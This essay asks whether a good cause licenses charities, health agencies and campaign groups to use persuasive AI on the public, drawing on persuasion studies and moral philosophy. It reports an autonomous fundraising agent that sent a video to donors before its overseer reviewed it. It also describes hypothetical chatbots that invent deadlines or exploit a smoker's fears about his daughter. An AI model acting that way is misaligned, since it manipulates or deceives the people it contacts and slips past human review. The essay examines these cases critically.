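# Does a good cause justify using persuasive AI on the public?

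## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Persuasive AI is an AI system, usually a language model, that someone uses to change what other people believe or do. The system may write appeals, choose who receives them or talk with people directly. Warnings about it tend to concern propaganda and fraud, but charities, health agencies and campaign groups can use the same tools for ends that most people would call good. The question, which belongs to the ethics of influence, is whether a good end changes what these groups may do to persuade people.

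A chatbot describes the work of a children's charity to a woman, answers her doubts about where the money goes and asks her for a donation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that AI was more than three times as effective at this as professional canvassers in an experiment with real donations to Save the Children.

A health agency's chatbot talks to a mother who is undecided about vaccinating her daughter against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancers. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of such conversations with parents.

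A campaign group might use AI to ask a man who already dislikes nuclear weapons to sign a petition with his name and email address. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign eight real British petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. In the larger of their two experiments, people who had this conversation for a few minutes were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted about a neutral topic.

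All three people may be glad afterwards, but none of them asked to be persuaded. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them Google DeepMind researchers, point out that people willingly submit to persuasion when they sign up for coaching or weight management. The donor and the petition signer have made no such arrangement, and the gains go largely to others. The beneficiaries of a cause, the people or animals it exists to help, are often not the people it asks for money or action. Vaccination is a mixed case because the mother decides and her daughter gets the protection.

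### How far charities already use AI

Nearly all large charities now use AI for something. In the Charity Digital Skills Report, an annual British survey, 79% of 807 respondents said in 2026 that they use it routinely (UK Fundraising, *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, 2026), up from 76% a year earlier (Civil Society, *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues*, 2026). Among larger organizations the share is 92%, according to a summary by the accountancy firm BHP (*Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, 2026). The fundraising software company Blackbaud surveyed 380 charity representatives, most of them from Britain's largest charities, and found that 91% use AI, up from 77% in 2025 and 57% in 2024 (Charity Times, *Nine in ten charities using AI but few exploring its ‘true potential’*). In the United States, 85% of 1,389 surveyed professionals at nonprofits, schools, healthcare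 organizations and foundations use AI at work (Blackbaud Institute, *Bridging the AI Effectiveness Gap*, 2026).

Much of charities' use of AI does not involve persuading the public. In the Charity Digital Skills Report, 63% of charities use AI for administration and project management. The 45% who use it for grant fundraising are mostly writing to trusts and foundations, where professional staff read the applications. Separating four levels of use helps show how much persuasive AI reaches the public. Each level leaves more of the work to AI than the one before: drafting appeals, choosing whom to target, holding conversations, and contacting people without human review.

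Blackbaud's *The Status of Fundraising 2025* (2025) surveyed about 1,700 people in five countries and found that the vast majority use generative AI to write copy for social media, emails and reports. Fewer than half of the American professionals whom the Blackbaud Institute surveyed in 2026 use AI for anything beyond basic content creation. When AI only drafts copy, a fundraiser can still read every word before it goes out, and the ethical questions are mostly the old ones about what an appeal may contain.

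Targeting uses a predictive model to estimate from data on past donors who will give, how much and when. In 2025 only 11% of Blackbaud's survey participants in the United States and Britain used AI to predict donor behavior, far fewer than used it for drafting. Mansfield (2026), who surveyed 826 nonprofits for the training site Nonprofit Tech for Good, found lower figures for narrower tasks. In that survey, 2.3% used predictive AI to identify likely mid-level or major donors, and 4.5% had donation forms that adjust the suggested amounts to the visitor. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the gap between 11% and 2.3% probably means little.

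In a conversation, unlike a letter, an AI system can respond to what the person has just told it. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that this permits closer targeting than a fixed message, that long exchanges allow influence in steps too small to notice, and that nobody can review the vast number of resulting conversations. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, adds that coherent, responsive text encourages people to treat it as the work of someone with intentions, whether or not they believe anyone is there. A donor may therefore feel some of the politeness or obligation toward a chatbot that she would feel toward a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of expert persuaders that political campaigns are reportedly already using AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

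Few organizations have taken the furthest step, which is to let AI contact people without human review. Only 1.2% of Mansfield's nonprofits used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for fundraising, and only at the most basic level. Givzey, a Boston company, makes the best-documented example, a "virtual engagement officer" that texts and emails donors and answers their replies. Cleveland State University's *Meet Ava, CSU's First Fully Autonomous AI Advancement Team Member* (2025) announced one that would learn supporters' interests and guide them to causes that fit their values.

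The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) shows what autonomy means day to day. Susan Lewers, a fundraising executive at the Illinois Institute of Technology, does not approve the system's emails in advance because she would not ask to read her human colleagues' emails either. The system once made a year-end video and texted it to everyone on its list before she had seen it. Lewers had "a moment of panic", then found that the video used only approved content. Her main safeguard is restricting the system to approved material, which protects against invented facts but does less to control which donor hears what, how often, or in what tone.

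This kind of use is growing quickly from a small base. Givzey reported $2 million in gifts across 50 institutions by July 2025. It has since reported passing $20 million with 200 partners, including UNICEF USA, The Salvation Army and the animal rights group PETA, according to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*. The company also says that about 43% of the donors its systems engaged gave more than the year before, but this is hard to interpret without a comparison to similar donors the systems didn't engage.

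Oversight has not kept up with even the simpler uses of AI. Civil Society reports that 44% of British charities take no action to manage AI risks. In the American survey, 76% of donors say it is important for organizations to disclose when and how they use AI, but only 26% of professionals say theirs does. The British Fundraising Regulator takes no side on whether charities should use AI. But in *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising*, its board member James tells them to have a person check AI-generated content for accuracy, fairness and legality before using it. That advice is difficult to follow when an AI sends its own messages.

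### Five words for influence

Rational persuasion is influence by honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. For example, a neighbor who wants a pedestrian crossing shows people the accident records for the junction and asks for their support. Rational persuasion can also involve emotion. The accident records may well be upsetting, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning includes relevant emotional information.

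Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's judgment instead of informing it. For example, a son who wants a loan from his mother might wait until she feels guilty about his childhood, spend the evening making her feel guiltier, and then ask. Philosophers disagree about what makes this manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues offer a working definition for AI. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behavior, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process. Without the last condition, the definition would cover every message that happens to benefit from a bias.

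Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. For example, a man selling a car says another buyer is coming at noon when there is no other buyer. El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, but it calls for different safeguards from other kinds of manipulation. A fact-checker would catch the car seller's lie. But the son asking for a loan may have said nothing false, and a chatbot that used his methods could pass every test of accuracy.

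A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or altering costs much. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level and keep selling cake at the same price. The donation forms in Mansfield's survey are nudges that AI fits to the individual. The form suggests a sum, and the donor can type another.

Mobilization means getting people who already sympathize with a cause to act on it. For example, a party volunteer might phone known supporters on polling day and offer them a lift. Mobilizing people is different from changing their minds. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and changed behavior mainly among those who did. But the term does not specify the method used, so a group that says it is only mobilizing its own supporters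 has not answered the charge that it manipulates them.

Real conversations mix these things. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about his body. We would have to judge each of the coach's remarks separately, and the same goes for a chatbot's.

### Process harm and outcome harm

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm is having one's judgment subverted, while outcome harm follows from the resulting belief or act. Even perfectly rational persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, someone might give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

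The reverse case, process harm without outcome harm, matters more for good causes. Suppose the health agency's chatbot infers from the mother's messages that she dreads other parents' disapproval, and plays on that dread until she books the appointment. The vaccine works, her daughter stays well, and the mother never regrets it, so there is no outcome harm. But she decided out of fear of disapproval, and the merits of the vaccine had nothing to do with it. The same messages would have moved her just as well toward a useless vaccine. The process harm occurs when she decides, so it does not depend on the result.

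Some people will deny that this is a harm. Someone who judges acts purely by their consequences can say that if the child is well protected and the mother is content, there is nothing to object to unless the practice does damage later. This disagreement is hard to avoid here because a good cause tends to produce good outcomes. The outcome can still be harmful, as when a donor gives more than she can afford. But where the money does what the charity promised and the donor can spare it, the remaining objection is to how the charity got her to give.

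### What "license" could mean

In this debate, a license is the permission that a good cause is said to give for using means that would otherwise be wrong. The word covers three claims that need different arguments.

One is that the good end outweighs a wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues report a common view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning a wrong that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh. On this view, the mother still has a complaint even if the agency acted rightly on balance. The agency also needs to show that an honest conversation would not have worked as well, since otherwise it had no need to wrong her.

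A bolder claim is that a good end makes the method not manipulative at all. If manipulation depends partly on the influencer's aim, then frightening a person about a real danger for her own sake may not count as manipulation. In that case the mother has no grounds for complaint, and there is no wrong for the good end to outweigh.

The remaining claim is that lawmakers, regulators or AI companies should set looser rules for good causes than for businesses. A legislature might, for example, let charities send automated texts that it forbids shops to send. Such a rule has to work for every organization that qualifies, including careless ones.

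These questions can have different answers in a single case. Suppose the chatbot falsely tells the mother that the clinic's last free appointments will go on Friday. She books one, and years later the vaccine spares her daughter a cancer. A reasonable person could hold that preventing the cancer outweighs the lie. It was still a lie, despite the agency's kind motive, because the agency caused a false belief on purpose. It also doesn't follow that a regulator should let health agencies invent deadlines. The permission would extend to every agency and every deadline, and parents who learned of it would have reason to doubt the real ones. If the regulator did allow it, an agency that invented deadlines just to meet a quarterly target would be following the rules but still doing wrong.

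There are four positions on whether a good cause justifies using persuasive AI on the public. The most permissive is that what the beneficiaries stand to gain can justify methods that would be wrong in selling a product. The second is that the same rules bind everyone, because a person's judgment deserves the same respect whoever is trying to persuade them. A stricter position is that good causes should meet a higher standard than businesses, because they depend on public trust and one charity's conduct can damage the rest. The strictest is that machines should not canvass the public, even for a good cause and with an honest message.

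## The case that a good cause widens the permitted means

The most permissive position starts with the people a charity helps. When a charity gives up a method that raises more money, the donor is spared some pressure, but someone who had no part in the conversation may go without food or treatment.

1. The stakes for the beneficiaries are large. A gift or a vaccination can prevent death or serious suffering.
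2. The intrusion on each person persuaded is small. It amounts to a few minutes of pressure and perhaps a sum that the person can spare.
3. The method works better than its alternatives, so giving it up means that fewer beneficiaries get help.
4. It is permissible to prevent a great harm at a much smaller moral cost, and it may be wrong not to.
5. So a good cause may use the method, and perhaps must.

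If it must, a charity that keeps to gentler methods wrongs the people it exists to help.

Evidence can overturn much of this argument, because what a gift achieves and how the method compares with its alternatives are factual matters. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, found that donation appeals written by a language model raised more than appeals written by people, though the differences were small. But a charity that wants permission to manipulate has to show that manipulative AI outperforms honest AI, not that AI outperforms people. The claim that the intrusion is small is only partly factual. Researchers can measure how upset people were and whether they regret giving, but not how much it matters that someone subverted their judgment. The principle in step 4 is a moral claim that no experiment can test.

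### The duty to aid

The best-known support for that principle is the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. He argued that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer thinks this duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help. He concludes that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that buying new clothes just to look well dressed is wrong.

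Singer's argument is about what people should give, but a fundraiser needs one about what she may do to make other people give. Singer partly provides this when he says that we ought to campaign for new standards of public and private giving, and he sympathizes with the view that campaigning matters more than giving. His argument also weakens the donor's complaint about the chatbot, because if she ought to have given the money anyway, she lost nothing she was entitled to keep.

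But Singer's principle limits the means we must use, because "doing something that is wrong in itself" is one of the sacrifices that can excuse us from helping. On the strong version of the principle, which he thinks correct, such a wrong excuses us only if it is comparable to the harm we could prevent, so having to manipulate someone a little would not excuse us from saving a life. His moderate version requires us to prevent very bad things only when we sacrifice nothing morally significant, so we would have no duty to help through manipulation serious enough to matter morally. Such manipulation might still be permissible, but a charity could no longer say that it had to manipulate people.

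### Overriding choices and frightening smokers

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, argues for overriding people's choices for their own good. She claims that people are so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that governments should ban cigarettes and make restaurants serve smaller portions. If a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it's a sports drink, and he won't believe a warning, we should grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are mistakes of this kind, and that we can decide when to interfere only by weighing the costs and benefits.

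She applies this to manipulation too. She considers nudges manipulative because they bypass reasoning, but not morally wrong. She objects that they don't work well enough. About 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite education, warnings and taxes, and a nudge leaves a determined smoker free to keep smoking.

Conly gives the permissive position only limited support. She could accept a manipulative anti-smoking chatbot in principle, but would expect a ban on cigarettes to do more good. She also rejects the idea of individuals interfering in each other's lives. She wants an elected government to override people's choices through laws, and a campaign group cannot claim that authority.

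The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in his review of Conly's *Against Autonomy*, objects that she considers only consequences. We can promote a value by producing as much of it as possible, but we can also honor it by refusing to violate it, even where a violation would do some good. Dworkin adds that people may rank other things above health, like cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. Smoking may be an easier case for Conly. Mohamed Ali (2024), in *Smoking & autonomy*, argues that smoking is not an autonomous act, because addiction and cognitive biases prevent smokers from reflecting on what they do. If that is right, a chatbot that pressures a smoker overrides less autonomy than it seems to. But a smoker who cannot think clearly about smoking may still be able to decide whether he wants a chatbot to talk to him about it.

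Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild, who study the ethics of public health, defended frightening health campaigns in 2016, writing that they "may in fact enhance autonomous choice" (quoted in BioEdge's *Does fear change behaviour*). A smoker may know the statistics on throat cancer but not what it is like to have it, and a disturbing film can show him. In *is it unethical to use fear in public health campaigns*, Chapman (2018) calls it "a perverse ethics" to keep life-changing information from the public because some people find it upsetting. He adds that tobacco advertising helped create the comfortable feelings that the warnings disturb.

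Bayer and Fairchild exclude outright deception and exaggerated risks. In *Appeal to fear in health care*, the test is also whether the warning is true. "Smoking kills, so quit" and "vaccines cause autism, so don't vaccinate" have the same form, but only the smoking warning is based on fact.

This defense covers vivid, true messages about the risk itself, but not messages that play on a mother's fear of other parents' disapproval, which give her no information about the disease. The defense would apply equally to a company selling nicotine patches, so the goodness of the cause is not what makes the frightening message acceptable.

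### One's own good and other people's

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, define paternalistic interventions as those that override people's express wishes in order to protect or benefit those same people. They sort the choices an intervention might override by whether the choice is voluntary and whether its bad effects fall mainly on the chooser or on others. Overriding a voluntary choice that mainly affects the chooser is strong paternalism, which they think is very hard to justify. Weak paternalism, which means stepping in when the person is badly informed, incompetent or under someone's control, is much easier to justify. If Mohamed Ali's argument works, overriding the choice to smoke counts as weak paternalism rather than strong.

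Vaccination fits this scheme fairly well. An adult who gets vaccinated protects himself and often the people he might otherwise infect. In the HPV case, the agency is protecting a child from a parent's mistake, which is easier to defend than protecting an adult from her own mistake.

Paternalism does not cover donations. A woman who declines to give to Save the Children has made no mistake about her health or her savings, and her money would help a stranger. Conly's paternalism is meant to help people reach their own goals, and hers may be a holiday. A defender could reply that many people want to be more generous than they are and never get around to it. That is surely true of some, but it justifies pressing only them, and only up to the amount they wish to give. A charity also has an obvious motive to assume everyone has that wish.

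The argument for pressing donors must therefore rest on the good of others. Public health practitioners have long accepted that we may restrict people who put others at risk, for example by spreading tuberculosis. But the woman who keeps her money only fails to relieve a danger she did not create. A defender needs Singer's argument to treat this as a comparable wrong. Someone could accept everything in Conly's book and still reject manipulative fundraising.

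Childress and colleagues warn that officials may exaggerate a choice's effects on others, or call the choice involuntary, to avoid having to respect people's autonomy. They suggest consistency as a safeguard. An agency that calls smokers' choices involuntary should be ready to say the same of other habits with similar causes.

### Manipulation above a threshold

On a more moderate version of the argument, manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, but a large enough benefit outweighs it. Let *B* be the extra good that manipulation does compared with the best honest method, and let *W* be the weight of the wrong. Someone who simply weighs consequences permits manipulation whenever *B* > *W*. Someone who believes in a threshold permits it only when *B* > *kW*, where *k* is well above 1. If *k* is 10, a benefit three times as weighty as the wrong is not enough. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely,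 but under either rule only the extra good counts, and a worse method needs a larger benefit to justify it.

In *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified*, Wilkinson argues that manipulation is less objectionable when it counters other manipulation. California once ran an advertisement in which men's cigarettes wilt as a beautiful woman approaches, while a voice links smoking to impotence. It played on male fears and blurred the difference between smoking being a leading cause of impotence and smoking being likely to cause it. But tobacco companies had spent years selling cigarettes as manly. If the advertisement jolts a smoker into thinking for himself, he gains autonomy. If it only replaces the companies' manipulation with the state's, he is no less autonomous than before, and he is healthier. Wilkinson's conditions include that the campaign must not use worse methods than its opponents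 and should free people from manipulation where it can.

Wilkinson contrasts this with a campaign that uses maternal guilt and selective evidence to promote breast screening, even though nobody has manipulated women into avoiding screening. Most fundraising looks more like the screening campaign, because advertisers compete for donors' money but have rarely manipulated them into refusing to help children.

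The threshold argument is also easy to misapply when an AI system talks to very large numbers of people. If a charity's chatbot has 100,000 conversations and manipulation raises the average gift by 50 cents, the charity gains $50,000. We should compare that total with 100,000 manipulated people, or 50 cents with one, rather than weigh everyone's money against one donor's few uncomfortable minutes. A defender might say that saving even one life outweighs any number of minor wrongs, but that would allow a charity to manipulate an entire country to save one person.

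### Five conditions, applied to an anti-smoking chatbot

Childress and colleagues propose five conditions for letting public health override values such as liberty and privacy: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. They do not think that public health always takes priority over these values, or the reverse. They wrote for public health, but they note that private groups, which do not have to justify themselves to voters as governments do, must also respect autonomy and privacy.

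In a hypothetical case, a health agency's chatbot texts smokers who gave their numbers to a clinic. One man mentions that he has a six-year-old daughter. The chatbot describes how people die of lung cancer, and whenever he changes the subject, it returns to the image of his daughter at his bedside, until he books an appointment with a stop-smoking service. Everything the chatbot told him is true, but it used his love for his daughter to wear him down.

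To meet the effectiveness condition, the agency must show that the chatbot will probably protect health. Bookings are weak evidence, because a man may book to end the conversation and never turn up. The agency should check months later who has stopped smoking. Research on fear does not settle the matter in advance. Bayer and Fairchild cite a 2015 meta-analysis that found fear appeals effective in nearly all circumstances, with no sign that they backfire. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the research as inconclusive and reports the opposing view that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and rarely work. A smoker can also block the chatbot.

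Proportionality requires the benefits to outweigh all the harms. If 50 of every 1,000 smokers quit after talking to an honest chatbot and 60 after talking to the frightening one, the frightening method accounts for ten of those who quit. Sparing ten people a high risk of early death could well justify a thousand upsetting conversations, but the agency must also count the 940 who had the conversation and still smoke, and any loss of public trust. Fairchild and Bayer (2021) themselves advised against fear in the Covid pandemic, writing in *In Public Health’s Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep* that such tactics might look like more political manipulation "even if ethically warranted", and could do as much harm as good.

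Necessity means looking for a less troubling way to reach the same goal. Paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment, for example, takes priority over detaining them. The agency doesn't have to try the honest chatbot first, but it must believe in good faith, for reasons it can defend, that the honest one would not be enough. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, point out that this condition ranks only methods that work equally well. If both chatbots got 50 people to quit, it would rule out the frightening one. If the honest one got 50 to quit and the frightening one 60, the condition would not settle the choice, and the agency would be back to weighing ten quitters against the wrong done to a thousand people. Childress and colleagues included necessity to avoid a purely utilitarian test, so on this reading it fails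 at that purpose whenever manipulation works even slightly better. A threshold requiring the advantage to be large could fill the gap.

Under the least infringement condition, the agency should remove anything the chatbot doesn't need. The chatbot could ask before describing a death, and stop when the man changes the subject. It could leave his daughter out unless he wants to talk about her, and afterwards delete what he said about her. Allen and Selgelid argue that this condition is logically equivalent to necessity, since both require us to check whether a method that infringes less would achieve the same result. Checking each tactic separately is still useful, because an agency with good reason to use a chatbot may have no good reason for many of its tactics.

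The last condition, public justification, is the hardest for this chatbot to meet. The agency must explain the infringement to the people affected whenever possible. It would have to tell smokers that its chatbot uses what they say about their children to frighten them into booking. Childress and colleagues allow rare exceptions to disclosure, such as when publicity about a cluster of suicides might cause more, but nothing comparable applies here. If smokers would refuse to talk once they knew, the agency is relying on their ignorance. The chatbot that keeps bringing up the smoker's daughter therefore probably could not meet all five conditions, but one that described lung cancer plainly, and only to smokers who agreed to hear it, could meet them if it helped people quit.

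### Does the argument permit too much?

The same premises seem to permit theft. A charity that holds a regular donor's bank details could take an extra $20 without asking. The money would do a lot of good, she can spare it, and taking it works better than requesting it. Defenders will say that theft is a more serious wrong than manipulation and so needs a stronger justification. But the stolen $20 costs her no more than $20 given under pressure. If theft is worse, that must be because it bypasses her consent, and manipulation also interferes with her control over her own money. Once we count that interference as a wrong, it is less obvious that manipulation is a small intrusion.

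People who judge acts only by their consequences can argue that theft would destroy trust in charities. That is a good reason not to steal when donors might find out, but it does not explain what is wrong with a theft that nobody notices.

The argument also has trouble with causes that are always urgent. We usually cross moral thresholds in exceptional circumstances, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to get someone to a hospital, but poverty and smoking are there every day. Singer accepts that, as things stand, his principle requires us to work full time to relieve great suffering. By the same reasoning, a charity that is permitted to manipulate donors today is permitted to do so tomorrow, and manipulation becomes its ordinary way of raising money. Groups on opposite sides of a petition could each claim the same permission. Defenders can avoid this by setting the threshold so high that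 everyday fundraising never reaches it. That seems the more plausible choice, but it leaves charities with almost none of the freedom the argument was meant to justify.

### What beneficiaries can claim

Another objection grants that the beneficiaries have a claim on the donor, but denies that this claim justifies manipulating her. Singer quotes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a person has in excess belongs by right to the poor. Even this demanding view gives the poor a claim only to material goods such as bread, clothing and money. A landlord who is owed rent can remind his tenant or take her to court, but he is not entitled to exploit her loneliness until she pays. Similarly, if donors owe money to the poor, charities can tell them so and governments can tax them openly.

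A defender can answer that the charity needs no right over anyone's mind. A passer-by who breaks a car window to save a child from the heat acts well despite having no right over the car, but he owes the owner an explanation and a new window. Likewise, a charity that manipulates a donor for the sake of a starving child should afterwards tell her what it did and offer to return the money. The method raises much less than it appears to if most donors would ask for their money back, and if most would let the charity keep it, the charity could probably have told them how it operates before asking.

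## The case that the same rules bind every cause

People who think the same rules bind every cause object to what manipulation does to the person being manipulated, which is the same whether her money goes to famine relief or to a company's shareholders. An honest charity can tell donors in advance how it plans to persuade them, and it owes them no apology or refund afterwards. They want the same to be true of all persuaders, whether they work for a business, a health agency or a campaign group.

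The usual argument for this view draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that we must respect people as rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". To a manipulator, a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it moves the person. For example, a fundraiser for an animal shelter might learn that a widower's late wife loved dogs. She could mention this because he might like to give in his wife's memory, and drop the subject if he wouldn't. If she mentions it because grieving people give more, and returns to it until he pays, she is using his grief to control him instead of respecting him as a rational agent.

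Good intentions don't obviously change this. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, argues that someone who manipulates you toward a goal you already have cares about your happiness but still doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue your goals. In the HPV example, the mother and the agency both want her daughter to stay healthy, but the agency takes over the decision about how to achieve that by playing on the mother's fear of disapproval. The argument is simpler in fundraising, because the goal is usually the charity's, not the donor's.

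### Why honest persuasion needs no license

On this view, a charity needs no special permission to give people reasons. According to Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, the standard position in bioethics is that offering people reasons you believe to be true is morally unproblematic and even shows respect for them. Galley goes further in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, arguing that we have a presumptive duty not to give up on moral persuasion merely because we doubt that others can engage with moral reasons, since giving up on people is itself paternalistic.

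So a charity may tell a stranger that children are dying, that $50 would help and that she ought to give it. It may show her a distressing photograph if the photograph is representative. It may use AI to do all this. It loses only the extra money that manipulation would have raised, which might be a lot or very little, depending on how well honest methods work.

Some philosophers doubt that autonomy explains what is wrong with manipulation. Sarah Buss points out that a manipulator usually leaves the choice to the other person, and relies on that person to make it. She adds that a self-governing person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship is full of it. One reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve their own ends, even when the final choice is theirs. Another is that enjoying a lover's charm does not mean agreeing to the same treatment from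 a health agency.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. The same-rules view can still hold if she is right, because a donor's rights over her money hold against charities as well as shops. The view requires only that whatever makes manipulation wrong still applies when the manipulator has a good purpose.

Patricia Greenspan's account is harder to reconcile with the view that the same rules bind every cause. She thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Blumenthal-Barby similarly asks what a person could reasonably expect from whoever is influencing her. A patient, for example, expects more candor from her doctor than from a car dealer. If that is right, the same general rule can require different conduct from different organizations, and a charity that people trust may have to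 be more careful than a shop.

### The defense of nudges

Nudges are a good test of this position because they are mild and their defenders want to use them for good ends. Sunstein (2024) counts reminders, warnings, GPS directions and default rules as nudges, but not taxes, fines or subsidies. Some nudges inform people and some make a choice easier. Most of the ethical problems come from those that rely on inertia and procrastination.

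The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges in their book *Nudge* (2008), arguing that a nudge leaves every option open and is meant to help people choose better by their own standards. They also pointed out that someone has to arrange the options anyway. A cafeteria manager, for example, must put some food at eye level and may as well choose fruit.

Thaler and Sunstein added a safeguard called the publicity test, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this test, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The cafeteria passes easily, since it could put up a sign explaining why the fruit comes first. A health agency that invents a deadline for free appointments fails, because admitting that the deadline was made up would defeat its purpose.

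The test catches methods that depend on secrecy, but an organization can pass it without treating people well, since some campaigners would willingly defend guilt-tripping on television. The result also depends on how much the organization has to disclose. "We personalize our messages" and "we look for what makes you feel guilty and mention it when you hesitate" could describe the same chatbot, but only the first sounds harmless. A useful version of the test would require the organization to give the more specific description to the people it contacts, rather than leave it in a policy document.

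The fact that some influence is inevitable doesn't justify every form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door, making the rival late for the interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the push. Similarly, every donation form must have some layout, but it doesn't follow that a charity may choose whichever layout best exploits its donors' inattention.

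### Shaping choices

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the best-known autonomy objection in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They accept that nudges barely affect freedom, meaning the options a person has. But they define autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation, and they think pushing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces it.

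Hausman and Welch therefore reject the idea that a nudge must be gentler than a law. Suppose subliminal messages worked and a government flashed "Brush your teeth!" on television screens. They think this might threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts. The driver resents the law but understands her situation and decides to comply, while the person brushing his teeth has made no such decision. By the same reasoning, a compulsory tax that pays for foreign aid could be more respectful than a manipulative appeal for it.

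Hausman and Welch object only to some nudges. They allow choice shaping where it is unavoidable, and they approve of measures that correct errors without favoring an option, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase. They distinguish nudges that make a person's reasoning worse from those that merely replace one distortion with another. Even in the second case, they think deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another in a way that accidental influence does not.

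They admit that purely rational persuasion may not exist, because people respond to a warm smile or an air of authority as well as to the argument. But they still see "a huge difference in aim and attitude" between offering someone facts and exploiting her inattention. That distinction seems right for people, but it is less clear how to apply it to software, which may have no attitude toward anyone.

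The claim that nudges serve people's own standards is also doubtful. Hausman (2022) notes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that Thaler and Sunstein judge choices against a person's "purified" preferences, roughly what she would want if she reasoned without error. But behavioral economics suggests that people have no stable preferences to purify. A charity that says it is helping a donor become as generous as she "really" wants to be may therefore be inventing that preference.

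In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By that definition, some nudges are manipulative but many are not, and he has allowed that manipulative ones can sometimes be justified. In *Manipulation* (2025), he proposes a right against manipulation and applies it to subjects including AI, deepfakes and nudges. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. Such a right would protect people from manipulation by charities as much as by businesses, unless the law made an exception.

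### Do nudges give reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) that many nudges do give people reasons, contrary to what both sides often assume. For example, when an employer enrolls its staff in a pension plan by default, employees may take the default as a recommendation from someone who knows more about pensions than they do. Following such a recommendation is usually sensible, so a default taken this way works through employees' reasoning, even if they never put that reasoning into words.

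If Levy is right, the same-rules view forbids much less than Hausman and Welch suggest. A suggested gift of $40 on a donation form could tell a new donor what other people give, or what amount would be useful. But a recommendation gives someone a reason only if the recommender chose it for relevant reasons, for example because $40 pays for a course of treatment. If a model picked $40 because people like the donor rarely object to it, she learns nothing about the charity's needs. She will probably assume otherwise, so the suggestion is closer to deception than to advice.

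Levy's argument also works better for defaults and suggested amounts, which were already fairly easy to defend, than for other tactics. For example, repeating a request until someone is too tired to refuse does not give her a new reason each time.

### Truthful health campaigns

A campaign can be accurate and still be hard to reconcile with respect for autonomy. Rossi and Yudell's 2012 article, *The use of persuasion in public health communication*, reviews the objections to persuasive health messages and concludes that persuasion is ethically problematic in some circumstances but not intrinsically. Brown (2025), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, reports that they accept persuasion as long as it does not coerce or control people. An agency that called a frightened patient every evening with accurate statistics until she gave in would fail that test, because the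 accuracy would not make the decision hers.

Brown thinks this still permits too much. Persuaders want a particular result, so they select the reasons that favor it, and a selection of true statements can mislead people. One common technique is to describe benefits and harms on different scales. A leaflet might say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If 4 in every 1,000 people would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury per 1,000 people, but the leaflet makes the benefit look 250 times as large as the harm.

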